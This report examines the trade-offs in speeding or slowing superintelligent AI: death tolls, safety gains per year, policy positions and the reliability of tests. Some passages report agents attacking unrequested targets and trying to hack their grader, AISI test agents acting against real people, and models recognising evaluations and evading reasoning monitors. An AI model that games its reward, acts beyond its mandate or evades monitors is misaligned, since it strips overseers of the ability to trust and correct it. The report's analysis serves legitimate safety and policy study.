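# Caution and Delay in Responding to the Risk of Superintelligent AI

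## What is being hurried or delayed

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, and people disagree about how fast they should go. Some want the companies to build it slowly, or to wait until someone can show that it is safe. Others say that waiting leads to avoidable deaths, strengthens rivals or may never end. People also disagree about when governments should restrain AI, since they could act too early, on weak evidence, or too late.

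### The technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer goal than superintelligence, is AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work. The border between the two is blurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does not draw a line between them because his argument does not depend on where it falls. A law would have to draw one, since inspectors need something to measure.

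Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The two most relevant to this report are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Training starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage, which uses the most computing power. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets tasks and strengthens behavior that scores well on them. Engineers don't write out the model's behavior line by line. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says developers largely grow AI rather than design it. Researchers can identify individual mechanisms inside a model but still lack an explanation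 of the whole.

That gap is a large part of what makes alignment difficult. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. An alignment failure in 2026 involved a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) and the AI company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal. The worry is that a later, more capable swarm could have the same fault. Pachocki has written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Mint, *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*).

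Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, in the extreme case without human involvement. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good argued that an advanced enough machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence (*RSI Is the New AGI*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a range of self-improvement. At one end, companies use models to write code that filters training data, as they have routinely done for years. At the other end, which AI cannot reach yet, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, and no human intervenes or understands what is going on.

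AI can already do a good deal. By December 2026 it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, takes this as a sign of how far two American companies have pulled ahead. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor. People still choose the goals. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt reached 15% of the human method's gain.

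Measures of activity make AI systems look somewhat more capable than they are. Anthropic says that its engineers merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Help Net Security reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for an employee.

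In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every four months, down from every seven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives better than 60% odds that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These forecasts come from people who sell the product, and progress may be slower than they expect because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. Anthropic has already found that its engineers' review of code is such a bottleneck,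 but the company still thinks progress is unlikely to stall.

### What a slowdown would slow

A slowdown would delay the next models but wouldn't affect today's products. Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as before. Businesses would keep finding uses for them.

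It matters which activity stops, because a developer can hold back the training of a new model, its release to customers, or its use inside the company to build further models without holding back the others. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its most advanced models, the Astra class, after tests suggested they had advanced hacking ability. Help Net Security reports that the computing power OpenAI gave to those models fell by about 59% in the following week, while its allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the drop. So a company can halt one model and still continue its research at nearly the same pace.

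A pause temporarily halts the development of more capable AI. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of capability without halting it. A ban prohibits the development of superintelligence and ends only if stated conditions are met.

### Two decisions that share a vocabulary

People use "caution" and "delay" when arguing about two separate decisions, how fast to build more capable AI and how soon to restrain that work while the danger is uncertain. Delaying a model and delaying a law that would restrain models have opposite effects on the pace of AI development.

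Developers mostly control how fast superintelligent AI is built. They have to choose a speed before anyone knows how dangerous the AI will be, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The danger turns out large | The danger turns out small |
|---|---|---|
| **Build fast** | Developers reach superintelligence before they can align it. People may lose control of it, and everyone may die, with no second attempt. | The speed costs little. Cures and wealth come early, though society has less time to adjust to the disruption. |
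| **Build slowly** | People die in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. The wait repays that loss only if safety work lowers the danger and less careful rivals do not take the lead. | People die in the meantime of the same diseases, and the wait buys almost no safety in return. Rivals may still take the lead. |

The worst outcome of building superintelligence fast is a single event that nobody can undo, while the harm from building it slowly accumulates every day. Bostrom puts the world's deaths from disease, aging and other causes at 170,000 a day and argues that no option is free of risk. He compares launching superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but otherwise faces a small daily risk of death that keeps adding up. He prefers this to the comparison opponents of haste often make with Russian roulette,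 in which a healthy player stands to gain nothing. The surgery comparison represents the stakes fairly but leaves out consent, because a few companies would be choosing for everyone alive, not just for themselves.

The table is also flawed because it treats the danger as fixed but unknown. Amodei objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully developers train, test and monitor their models. If he is right, building AI slowly can move the world from the left-hand column to the right-hand one, but only if people put the extra time to use.

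How soon to restrict the development of superintelligent AI is mainly a decision for governments. The International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, calls the difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI improves faster than evidence about its risks emerges. Waiting for firm proof may mean acting too late, but according to One Giant Leap's summary of the report, *The AI evidence dilemma*, acting on too little evidence also carries risks.

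People who want to regulate AI early and people who want to wait can both correctly call themselves cautious. The first group is cautious about AI, because if the danger is real, a law passed after a disaster would be too late to prevent it. Those who would wait are cautious about the law. They worry that a rule against a danger nobody has measured may block useful work or target the wrong problem.

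The same person can move from waiting to acting without changing principles. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause or slow AI made little sense because studying the dangers of strong models using the weak ones available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 the models had become informative, and Amodei was calling for a slower pace. In both years, he judged slowing down by what people would do with the extra time.

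Legislatures complicate the choice because they are slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A government that waits for proof before it starts legislating must therefore also wait for the law to pass.

Decisions about how fast to build AI and how soon to regulate it don't have to go together. Mint reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become more common until shared safety standards exist, which would mean slowing development before any law is passed. A government could also act early without slowing anyone. OpenAI has asked for one such rule, which would require AI companies to disclose publicly how far they have come toward recursive self-improvement.

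### Where the main parties stand

Five positions recur in the debate. They run roughly from the slowest to the fastest:

- The AI-safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose proposal Bostrom summarizes, want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms.
- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible and then an internationally agreed slowdown that includes China, as Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets out.
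- Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants pacing instead, with legislation to hold every frontier developer to it.
- Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, would in many scenarios move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.
- The Trump administration rejects a slowdown in what it sees as a race, chiefly against China, and Alberto quotes the president as saying that "whoever wins AI wins."

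Fewer of these people disagree about *whether* to build superintelligence than the slogans suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but on Bostrom's reading they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. Bostrom also wants a pause, but at the end of development, whereas the AI Futures Project wants one now. The administration has also gone further than its rhetoric by advocating, in its White House Accord on Super Intelligence, steps similar to Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

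The value of a slowdown depends largely on how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. A slowdown among American companies might achieve most of what is needed if Amodei is right, but Lifland's estimate would make a deal with China necessary. Neither essay supports its estimate with a measurement.

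### What a judge of any proposal has to ask

The order of the questions matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. Nobody can say how long to wait without some estimate of how much harm and how much good a year of waiting would do.

1. What does a year of delay cost, and does the count include only people alive today or also people not yet born?
2. How far does the chance of catastrophe fall in that year if people spend it on safety work?
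3. Given those two figures, how long a delay gives the best result?
4. Does the answer survive rivals who carry on, developers who evade the rules, and the chance that a pause never ends?
5. Which measure would bring about the delay, and how much later would dangerous capabilities really arrive because of it?
6. Is the evidence firm enough for governments to impose that measure now, or would better evidence come in time to be useful?
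7. What have public campaigns for and against slowing down changed so far, and would another one help the proposal or set it back?

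## Counting what a year of delay costs

Arguments against waiting usually start from the number of people who die in the meantime. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, agrees with official statistics. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which uses United Nations data, gives 170,463 a day for 2024. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put the total for 2025 at 63 million and report that it will probably keep rising for decades as the world's population ages.

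Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery depends on these deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On that assumption, someone who dies just before the treatments arrive loses many centuries of life.

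The comparison also allows for waiting, since a heart patient may sensibly put off an operation if a more skillful surgeon is on the way. But that patient bears all the risk of the delay, whereas when a society waits, the people who die in the meantime are mostly not the people who gain most from a safer launch.

### Which deaths a delay causes

A year's delay would cause only those of the year's 62 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, and only if the launch would have gone well.

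Medicine could plausibly prevent a large share of these deaths. According to The Lancet's *New Global Burden of Disease Study*, non-communicable diseases, led by heart disease, stroke and diabetes, account for nearly two-thirds of the world's deaths and ill health. Violence and accidents would be harder for new treatments to prevent. Even without superintelligence, ordinary medicine would save some of these people. The world's age-adjusted death rate has fallen by 67% since 1950.

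Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well and would prevent half of all deaths if it did. A year's delay would then mean failing to prevent an expected 25 million deaths (62 million deaths a year × 0.5 × 0.8). Both inputs are guesses, and the result is proportional to each. Someone who gives superintelligence only a 10% chance of going well would get about 3 million. Yudkowsky and Soares think a launch would almost certainly kill everyone, so their figure would be close to zero.

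When the deaths from a delay occur also depends on when treatments reach patients. Suppose the first treatments finish their trials five years after launch, then spread steadily over ten years until they prevent all 25 million deaths a year. A one-year delay moves that whole schedule back by a year. Nobody dies because of the delay while it lasts, or for several years afterwards. Then, in each of the ten years of the rollout, 2.5 million more people die than would have without the delay, which still adds up to 25 million.

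So if trials are slow, the deaths caused by a delayed launch come later but still occur, though ordinary medicine has more time to find some of the same cures. In this example, a government that got the treatments through trials and out to patients a year faster would save as many lives as a year's delay in the launch would lose.

Bostrom acknowledges that medical discoveries made by AI just short of AGI would have to pass clinical trials and then reach the whole world. In his basic model, though, the death rate drops on the day of a successful launch. A superintelligence might shorten trials, but it could not easily avoid the need to observe a drug's effects on people over several years.

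His calculations also make short delays look deadlier than the death count does. He treats 40 remaining years of life as a constant 1-in-40, or 2.5%, chance of dying each year. The actual figure is 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people, or 0.77%, according to *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED. Most people's risk of dying is small now and much larger later, so a constant rate counts some deaths decades too early. For a delay of a year or two, it overstates the loss about threefold. The overstatement is smaller for a delay of several decades, because people alive today would grow old during it.

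### Growth, poverty and lost services

A delay also postpones whatever wealth superintelligence would create. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that it would raise the growth of the world economy from 3% a year to 10%. If the faster growth started a year late, the economy would be about 6% smaller than it would otherwise have been for as long as that growth lasted. A rich household would barely notice a loss of that size, but a household near subsistence could lose food, schooling or medical care, provided that the new wealth would have reached it.

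Bostrom represents such gains with a multiplier on the quality of life. In one version, life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. Raising the multiplier to 1,000 or 10,000 makes little further difference to his results, because once the later life is long and good enough, they depend almost entirely on whether people survive to enjoy it. Growth therefore adds less to his case for speed than the deaths during a delay do.

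The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimated a narrower loss, the value of the AI services that customers would go without. In Gan's scenario, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path on a later schedule. In the version with the smallest loss, the developer spends 7.5 months on safety, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. In a more demanding version, which assumes safety research is less productive, customers lose 13% over five years and receive no services for the first two.

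These losses are small because the developer's computing power doubles every six months, so most of the services provided over the five years come near the end. Gan took the scenario's main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments because nobody has measured them. The percentages also leave out deaths and poverty, so they describe the inconvenience of a delay better than the harm to people.

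### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

While people wait for superintelligence, they remain exposed to other dangers that it might have reduced. How much risk the delay adds depends on the kind of danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a distinction from Bostrom's earlier work between state risks and step risks. A *state risk*, such as nuclear war, accumulates while the world stays vulnerable to it. A *step risk* comes all at once with a particular event, such as the launch of the first superintelligence, and waiting longer beforehand does not add to it.

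McAleese takes estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

| Source of danger | How McAleese classes it | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | Accumulates | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | Accumulates | 1 in 10,000 |
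| Nuclear war | Accumulates | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | Accumulates | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | Accumulates | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | One-off | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | One-off | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin | One-off | 1 in 50 |
| Unaligned AI | One-off | 1 in 10 |

The accumulating risks add up to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times as much. If the accumulating risks were the only other dangers, a long delay would add little risk by comparison.

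The one-off risks from other technologies are much larger, at about 8% over the century, and they are the basis of McAleese's best argument for haste. An aligned superintelligence can help people survive dangerous biotechnology if it arrives first. Otherwise, people have to survive the biotechnology without that help and then face the risk from AI. But building superintelligence sooner leaves less time to work on alignment. McAleese would rather slow the other dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which would change the order without hurrying AI.

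Spread evenly over a century, that 8% comes to 0.08% for each year of delay, still far below McAleese's one point of safety. But this average understates the risk of delay in the years when a technology becomes available, because the danger would be concentrated then. Engineered pandemics also fit poorly in the one-off class, because the risk recurs every year once many people can make a dangerous pathogen. Bostrom fears that AI just short of AGI could create such a dangerous period by spreading the ability to make bioweapons, enabling swarms of autonomous drones or raising the stakes between rival powers. A pause begun then would add more risk than one begun earlier.

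In Gan's model, AI poses two kinds of risk. A capable model could do serious harm in any month it is in use. Training a stronger model adds a separate risk, which depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. Slowing down therefore leaves the risk from the same advances unchanged but gives models already in use more months in which to do harm. A pause stops the risk from new advances while it lasts, but the risk from existing models keeps accumulating. At a 1% hazard per month, the chance of catastrophe over a year is about 11%. Unless people use the extra time to make AI safer, delay can raise the total risk from AI itself.

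### Counting people who do not exist yet

The count so far includes only people who already exist. Judging outcomes only by their effects on these people is called a *person-affecting view*. An *impersonal view* also includes everyone who will or could live in the future, which makes the loss from delay look vastly larger.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates the potential lives lost by delaying advanced technology in general. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilization might draw enough computing power from each star to perform 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. At those rates, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives each century, so every second of delay in settling it forfeits about 10²⁹ potential lives. Even if simulated people could not live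 at all and each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay, even though these numbers, taken alone, seem to favor moving as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades loses a tiny fraction of the available time, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years. Bostrom therefore estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

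The same trade-off can be calculated for people alive today. With 8.3 billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths.

| Whose lives count | Cost of a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk that would repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, with the illustrative corrections above | 25 million lives | 0.3 percentage points |
| Existing people, counting every death in the year | 62 million lives | 0.75 percentage points |
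| Everyone who could ever live | About 10³⁶ potential lives | 0.0000001 percentage points |

Delay must improve safety about three million times as much to be justified on the person-affecting view as on the impersonal view, according to the illustrative count. The choice of view therefore affects the answer far more than any dispute about medical trials or growth rates.

The impersonal result depends on some moral assumptions. The future lives must be worth living, each must count in full however many others there are, and a distant life must not count for much less than a near one. Bostrom shows that the conclusion still holds if the last two assumptions are relaxed somewhat. It fails if bringing a happy person into existence benefits nobody. The argument supports safety, so it favors delay only where delay makes the world safer. If waiting gave a reckless rival the lead, or if a pause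 became permanent, the same calculation would count against delay.

Bostrom's recent preference for speed is consistent with this reasoning. He argued in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first. He leaned towards speed on this person-affecting view, provided there was some chance that people now alive would live long enough to benefit.

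In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to basing the 2026 analysis on that view. Apart from the question of whether people have consented to the risk, he argues that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculation gives that preference no weight. The objection matters even if only living people count. If they want humanity to continue, extinction harms them by more than the years of life they lose, so the safety gain needed to justify a year's delay is less than 0.3 points.

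### Who bears the cost

Individual risks differ widely from the averages above. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 1-in-1,400 chance of dying in a given year and can wait for a safer launch at little personal risk. Someone with terminal cancer may not survive a six-month delay. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people whose lives are bad now have less to lose.

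However, what people want doesn't depend only on their age and self-interest. Haggstrom, who is 58, finds a rush to superintelligence abhorrent and worries that it will kill him before he is 65. Older people may also accept a slower pace for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom expects this effect to roughly cancel out, because younger people care about their parents and grandparents too.

Poverty is harder to account for than age. INED puts life expectancy at 64.4 years in Africa and 80.1 in Northern America. Yet a smaller share of people die each year in Africa, 7.5 per 1,000 compared with 8.9 in Northern America, because Africa's population is so young. If we count deaths, relatively more of the harm from delay therefore falls on rich, aging regions. If we count lost years of life, some of that harm shifts back to poor regions, since people there tend to die younger. Bostrom notes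 that the gap in remaining years between rich and poor countries is much smaller than the gap at birth, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average.

Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst-off (prioritarianism) will therefore tend to favor more speed than the plain averages do. The result depends partly on what counts as being badly off. Some people hold that about 70 years make a full life and that later years add little. On that view the young have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of a normal lifespan, and the best launch date is considerably later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks late years seem to have little value mainly because they so often bring illness and loneliness, and he expects superintelligence to remove much of that burden. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds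 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The claim that the poor gain most from speed rests on a weak assumption that new treatments will reach them. Out of every 1,000 babies born in Africa, 41.9 die before their first birthday, compared with 4.6 in Northern America. Most of that difference arises because existing care, clean water and medicine haven't reached the families who need them. If new treatments spread as unevenly as the old ones have, the rich will receive them first, and a year's delay will harm the poor less than their need suggests. Governments could also save many of the same children now by providing what already exists, however fast AI develops.

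### What existing models would still provide

Rodriguez argues that today's models, which would keep running during a halt, could transform science, medicine and the economy even if no newer ones were built, because people have barely begun to use them. If that is right, some of the benefits counted as lost to delay would arrive anyway.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much customers would still benefit during a pause. At full speed, the developer in the scenario uses half its computing power to build better models, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. If it paused and gave everything to customers, the value of their services would immediately rise by about half, but nobody would be using the pause to make AI safer. If it moved only the development half into safety research, customers would keep their 45% share of the computing power, which quadruples in a year. In Gan's formula,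 a fourfold increase in computing power doubles the value of the services, though customers would miss the added benefit of better models. All this assumes that the developer keeps buying chips at the same rate, which investors might not fund without the prospect of better models.

The health benefit is less certain. Existing models can help researchers search the literature, design molecules and analyze trials, and AI's recent results in mathematics show that it can make real discoveries. Curing aging is much harder, and the long lives in Bostrom's calculation depend on it. Nobody has measured what share of the preventable deaths today's models could eventually prevent. A quarter seems a reasonable guess, given how much illness comes from diseases that doctors can already partly treat. That would reduce the illustrative death toll from a year's delay from 25 million to about 19 million.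 If the share were half, the toll would be about 12 million.

Existing models could also make waiting less dangerous by contributing to a medical breakthrough before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a launch and face about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten, because the yearly risk over the last 45 years would be a tenth of today's. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

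## Estimating how much safety a year of delay buys

On the illustrative count of deaths above, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.3 percentage points. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research lowers it by about one point. Nobody has measured the real figure, which probably varies with what people do with the year and how close they are to superintelligence when they delay.

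### What has to happen during the delay

Extra time can lower the risk through alignment research, testing, security and adaptation by the rest of society. Waiting alone achieves none of them.

Alignment research helps if it produces better ways to train models and developers use them on the next model. Testers have measured one gain in safeguards, the protections that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. This figure measures progress in preventing people from misusing models, and nobody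 has a comparable one for keeping models from pursuing goals of their own.

Testing helps if the tests are hard enough for the new model and the developer is willing to postpone a launch when the model fails. Hard tests take time to build. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, in a median time of about 15 hours, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. At that pace of test building, a three-month delay would be too short to produce another such test.

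Security matters because a delay binds only the developer. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model, and a thief who takes them during a delay has no reason to wait. The developer therefore has to strengthen its defenses before it trains a model worth stealing, and they have to hold against attackers who use AI.

AISI has shown that a short pause can produce security improvements. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken action against real people. It stopped its riskiest tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. By October 1 it had made the changes and could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).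 This work secured test environments, not model weights, and protecting weights from a determined government would be a much bigger job.

Adaptation depends on thousands of organizations that no AI developer controls. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. One of its senior technologists said that only the urgency of this advice was new, so many organizations had already had time to follow it but hadn't. Adaptation also requires experience of living with weaker AI, and Bostrom warns that a pause in development could leave the world without it. A delay that holds back new models while people keep using existing ones avoids part of that problem.

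### When the time is worth most

Bostrom expects monthly safety progress to change sharply when AGI becomes technically possible. Before then, in what he calls Phase 1, he assumes moderate progress, because safety researchers have to work on weaker systems without knowing which design will eventually matter. Once an AGI-ready system exists, they can study it directly, probe it while slowly raising its capability, and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then becomes slower and slower because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

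In Bostrom's model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year within each phase. If the risk at the start of a phase is *p* and the yearly share is *g*, then after *t* years the risk is *p*(1 − *g*)ᵗ. The table applies that formula to a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe on the day it becomes ready. The phase lengths follow Bostrom's descriptions, but the rates are illustrative.

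| Phase after AGI is ready | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, the burst | 3 months | 90% | 20% → 11.2% |
| 2b, fast progress | 1 year | 50% | 11.2% → 5.6% |
| 2c, progress at the old rate | 4 years | 20% | 5.6% → 2.3% |
| 2d, a long tail | First 10 years | 2% | 2.3% → 1.9% |

The first three months remove more risk than the following 15 years would if those years started from the same point in the long tail. They also remove nearly as much risk as all the later phases shown combined. That is why Bostrom would rather hurry towards AGI and stop just before full deployment than slow down now.

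But the same formula supports hurrying less than it first appears to, because the phases multiply and so their order doesn't affect the final risk. Suppose a developer will use the burst and the year of fast progress anyway, and would launch at 5.6%. An extra year of research before AGI, at 20% a year, would lower the launch risk to 4.5%, and so would an extra year afterwards, in phase 2c. On these assumptions, late delay is far better than early delay for about the first 15 months. After that, the timing makes no difference to safety until the long tail begins, when early delay becomes better.

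### Whether the burst will come

Bostrom assumes the burst and gives no measurement of it. Much depends on whether AI can do the safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" for AI that does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Anyone who reaches that point safely can do at least as well as people would have done alone, and much faster.

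Some of the best evidence that this could happen comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which Claude agents tried to repair ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and get a score on three to five public benchmarks. The score was based on the original model's shortfall from a perfect result, and measured the share of that gap the method had closed. A monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model, and the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from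 the agents to test whether each repair generalized.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also outperformed people, but the comparison favored the agents. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average, though the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, taking the highest of that many noisy scores overstates how well the best method works.

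A follow-up at Anthropic looks more like a small version of Bostrom's burst. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap by Anthropic's measures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Nobody has tested whether such gains survive a long stretch of further reinforcement learning.

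All of this work concerned failures that somebody already knew how to measure. Much of alignment research instead depends on judging which problems matter and whether an argument about a future system is sound. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgment in AI models. Experienced researchers scored proposals for safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored clearly higher, the paper estimates that another researcher would pick the higher-scoring one 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by guessing, given so few pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

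A commenter on the online discussion of *TASTE* objects that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model used little computing effort and had no web search. The objection is reasonable, and better-equipped models might do well. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing here despite their strength at other tasks, which is some evidence that research judgment doesn't automatically come with general capability.

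Poor judgment would do worse than waste effort. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. The paper traces the danger to errors that many results share, because the agents have the same weights and training data, the studies rest on the same assumptions, and the people reading them have the same biases. Suppose ten checks each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw. All ten will miss it about once in ten million cases if the checks are independent, but 20% of the time if they share one blind spot. A developer who assumes independence will be far too confident, and a burst of automated research would produce many more results that share errors.

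### Whether tests of the real system can be trusted

The burst also depends on getting accurate information from the real system. In Bostrom's version of testing, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 10% risk is then 18 times as likely to pass one test as a system with a 95% risk, but less than twice as likely to pass five in a row as a system with a 20% risk. So even if systems don't game the tests, testing does little to distinguish a fairly safe system from one that is twice as dangerous, though it is good at catching very dangerous ones.

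If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, passing is no evidence that it is safe, since a dangerous model would pass just as often. This is now a practical problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the figure doesn't show that Mythos was hiding anything, but it does make good behavior in those tests weaker evidence of behavior elsewhere.

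OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, similarly notes more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitors that read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that, across the models AISI tests before release, many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. If that continues, the real system will be easier to access than today's weaker ones but harder to monitor.

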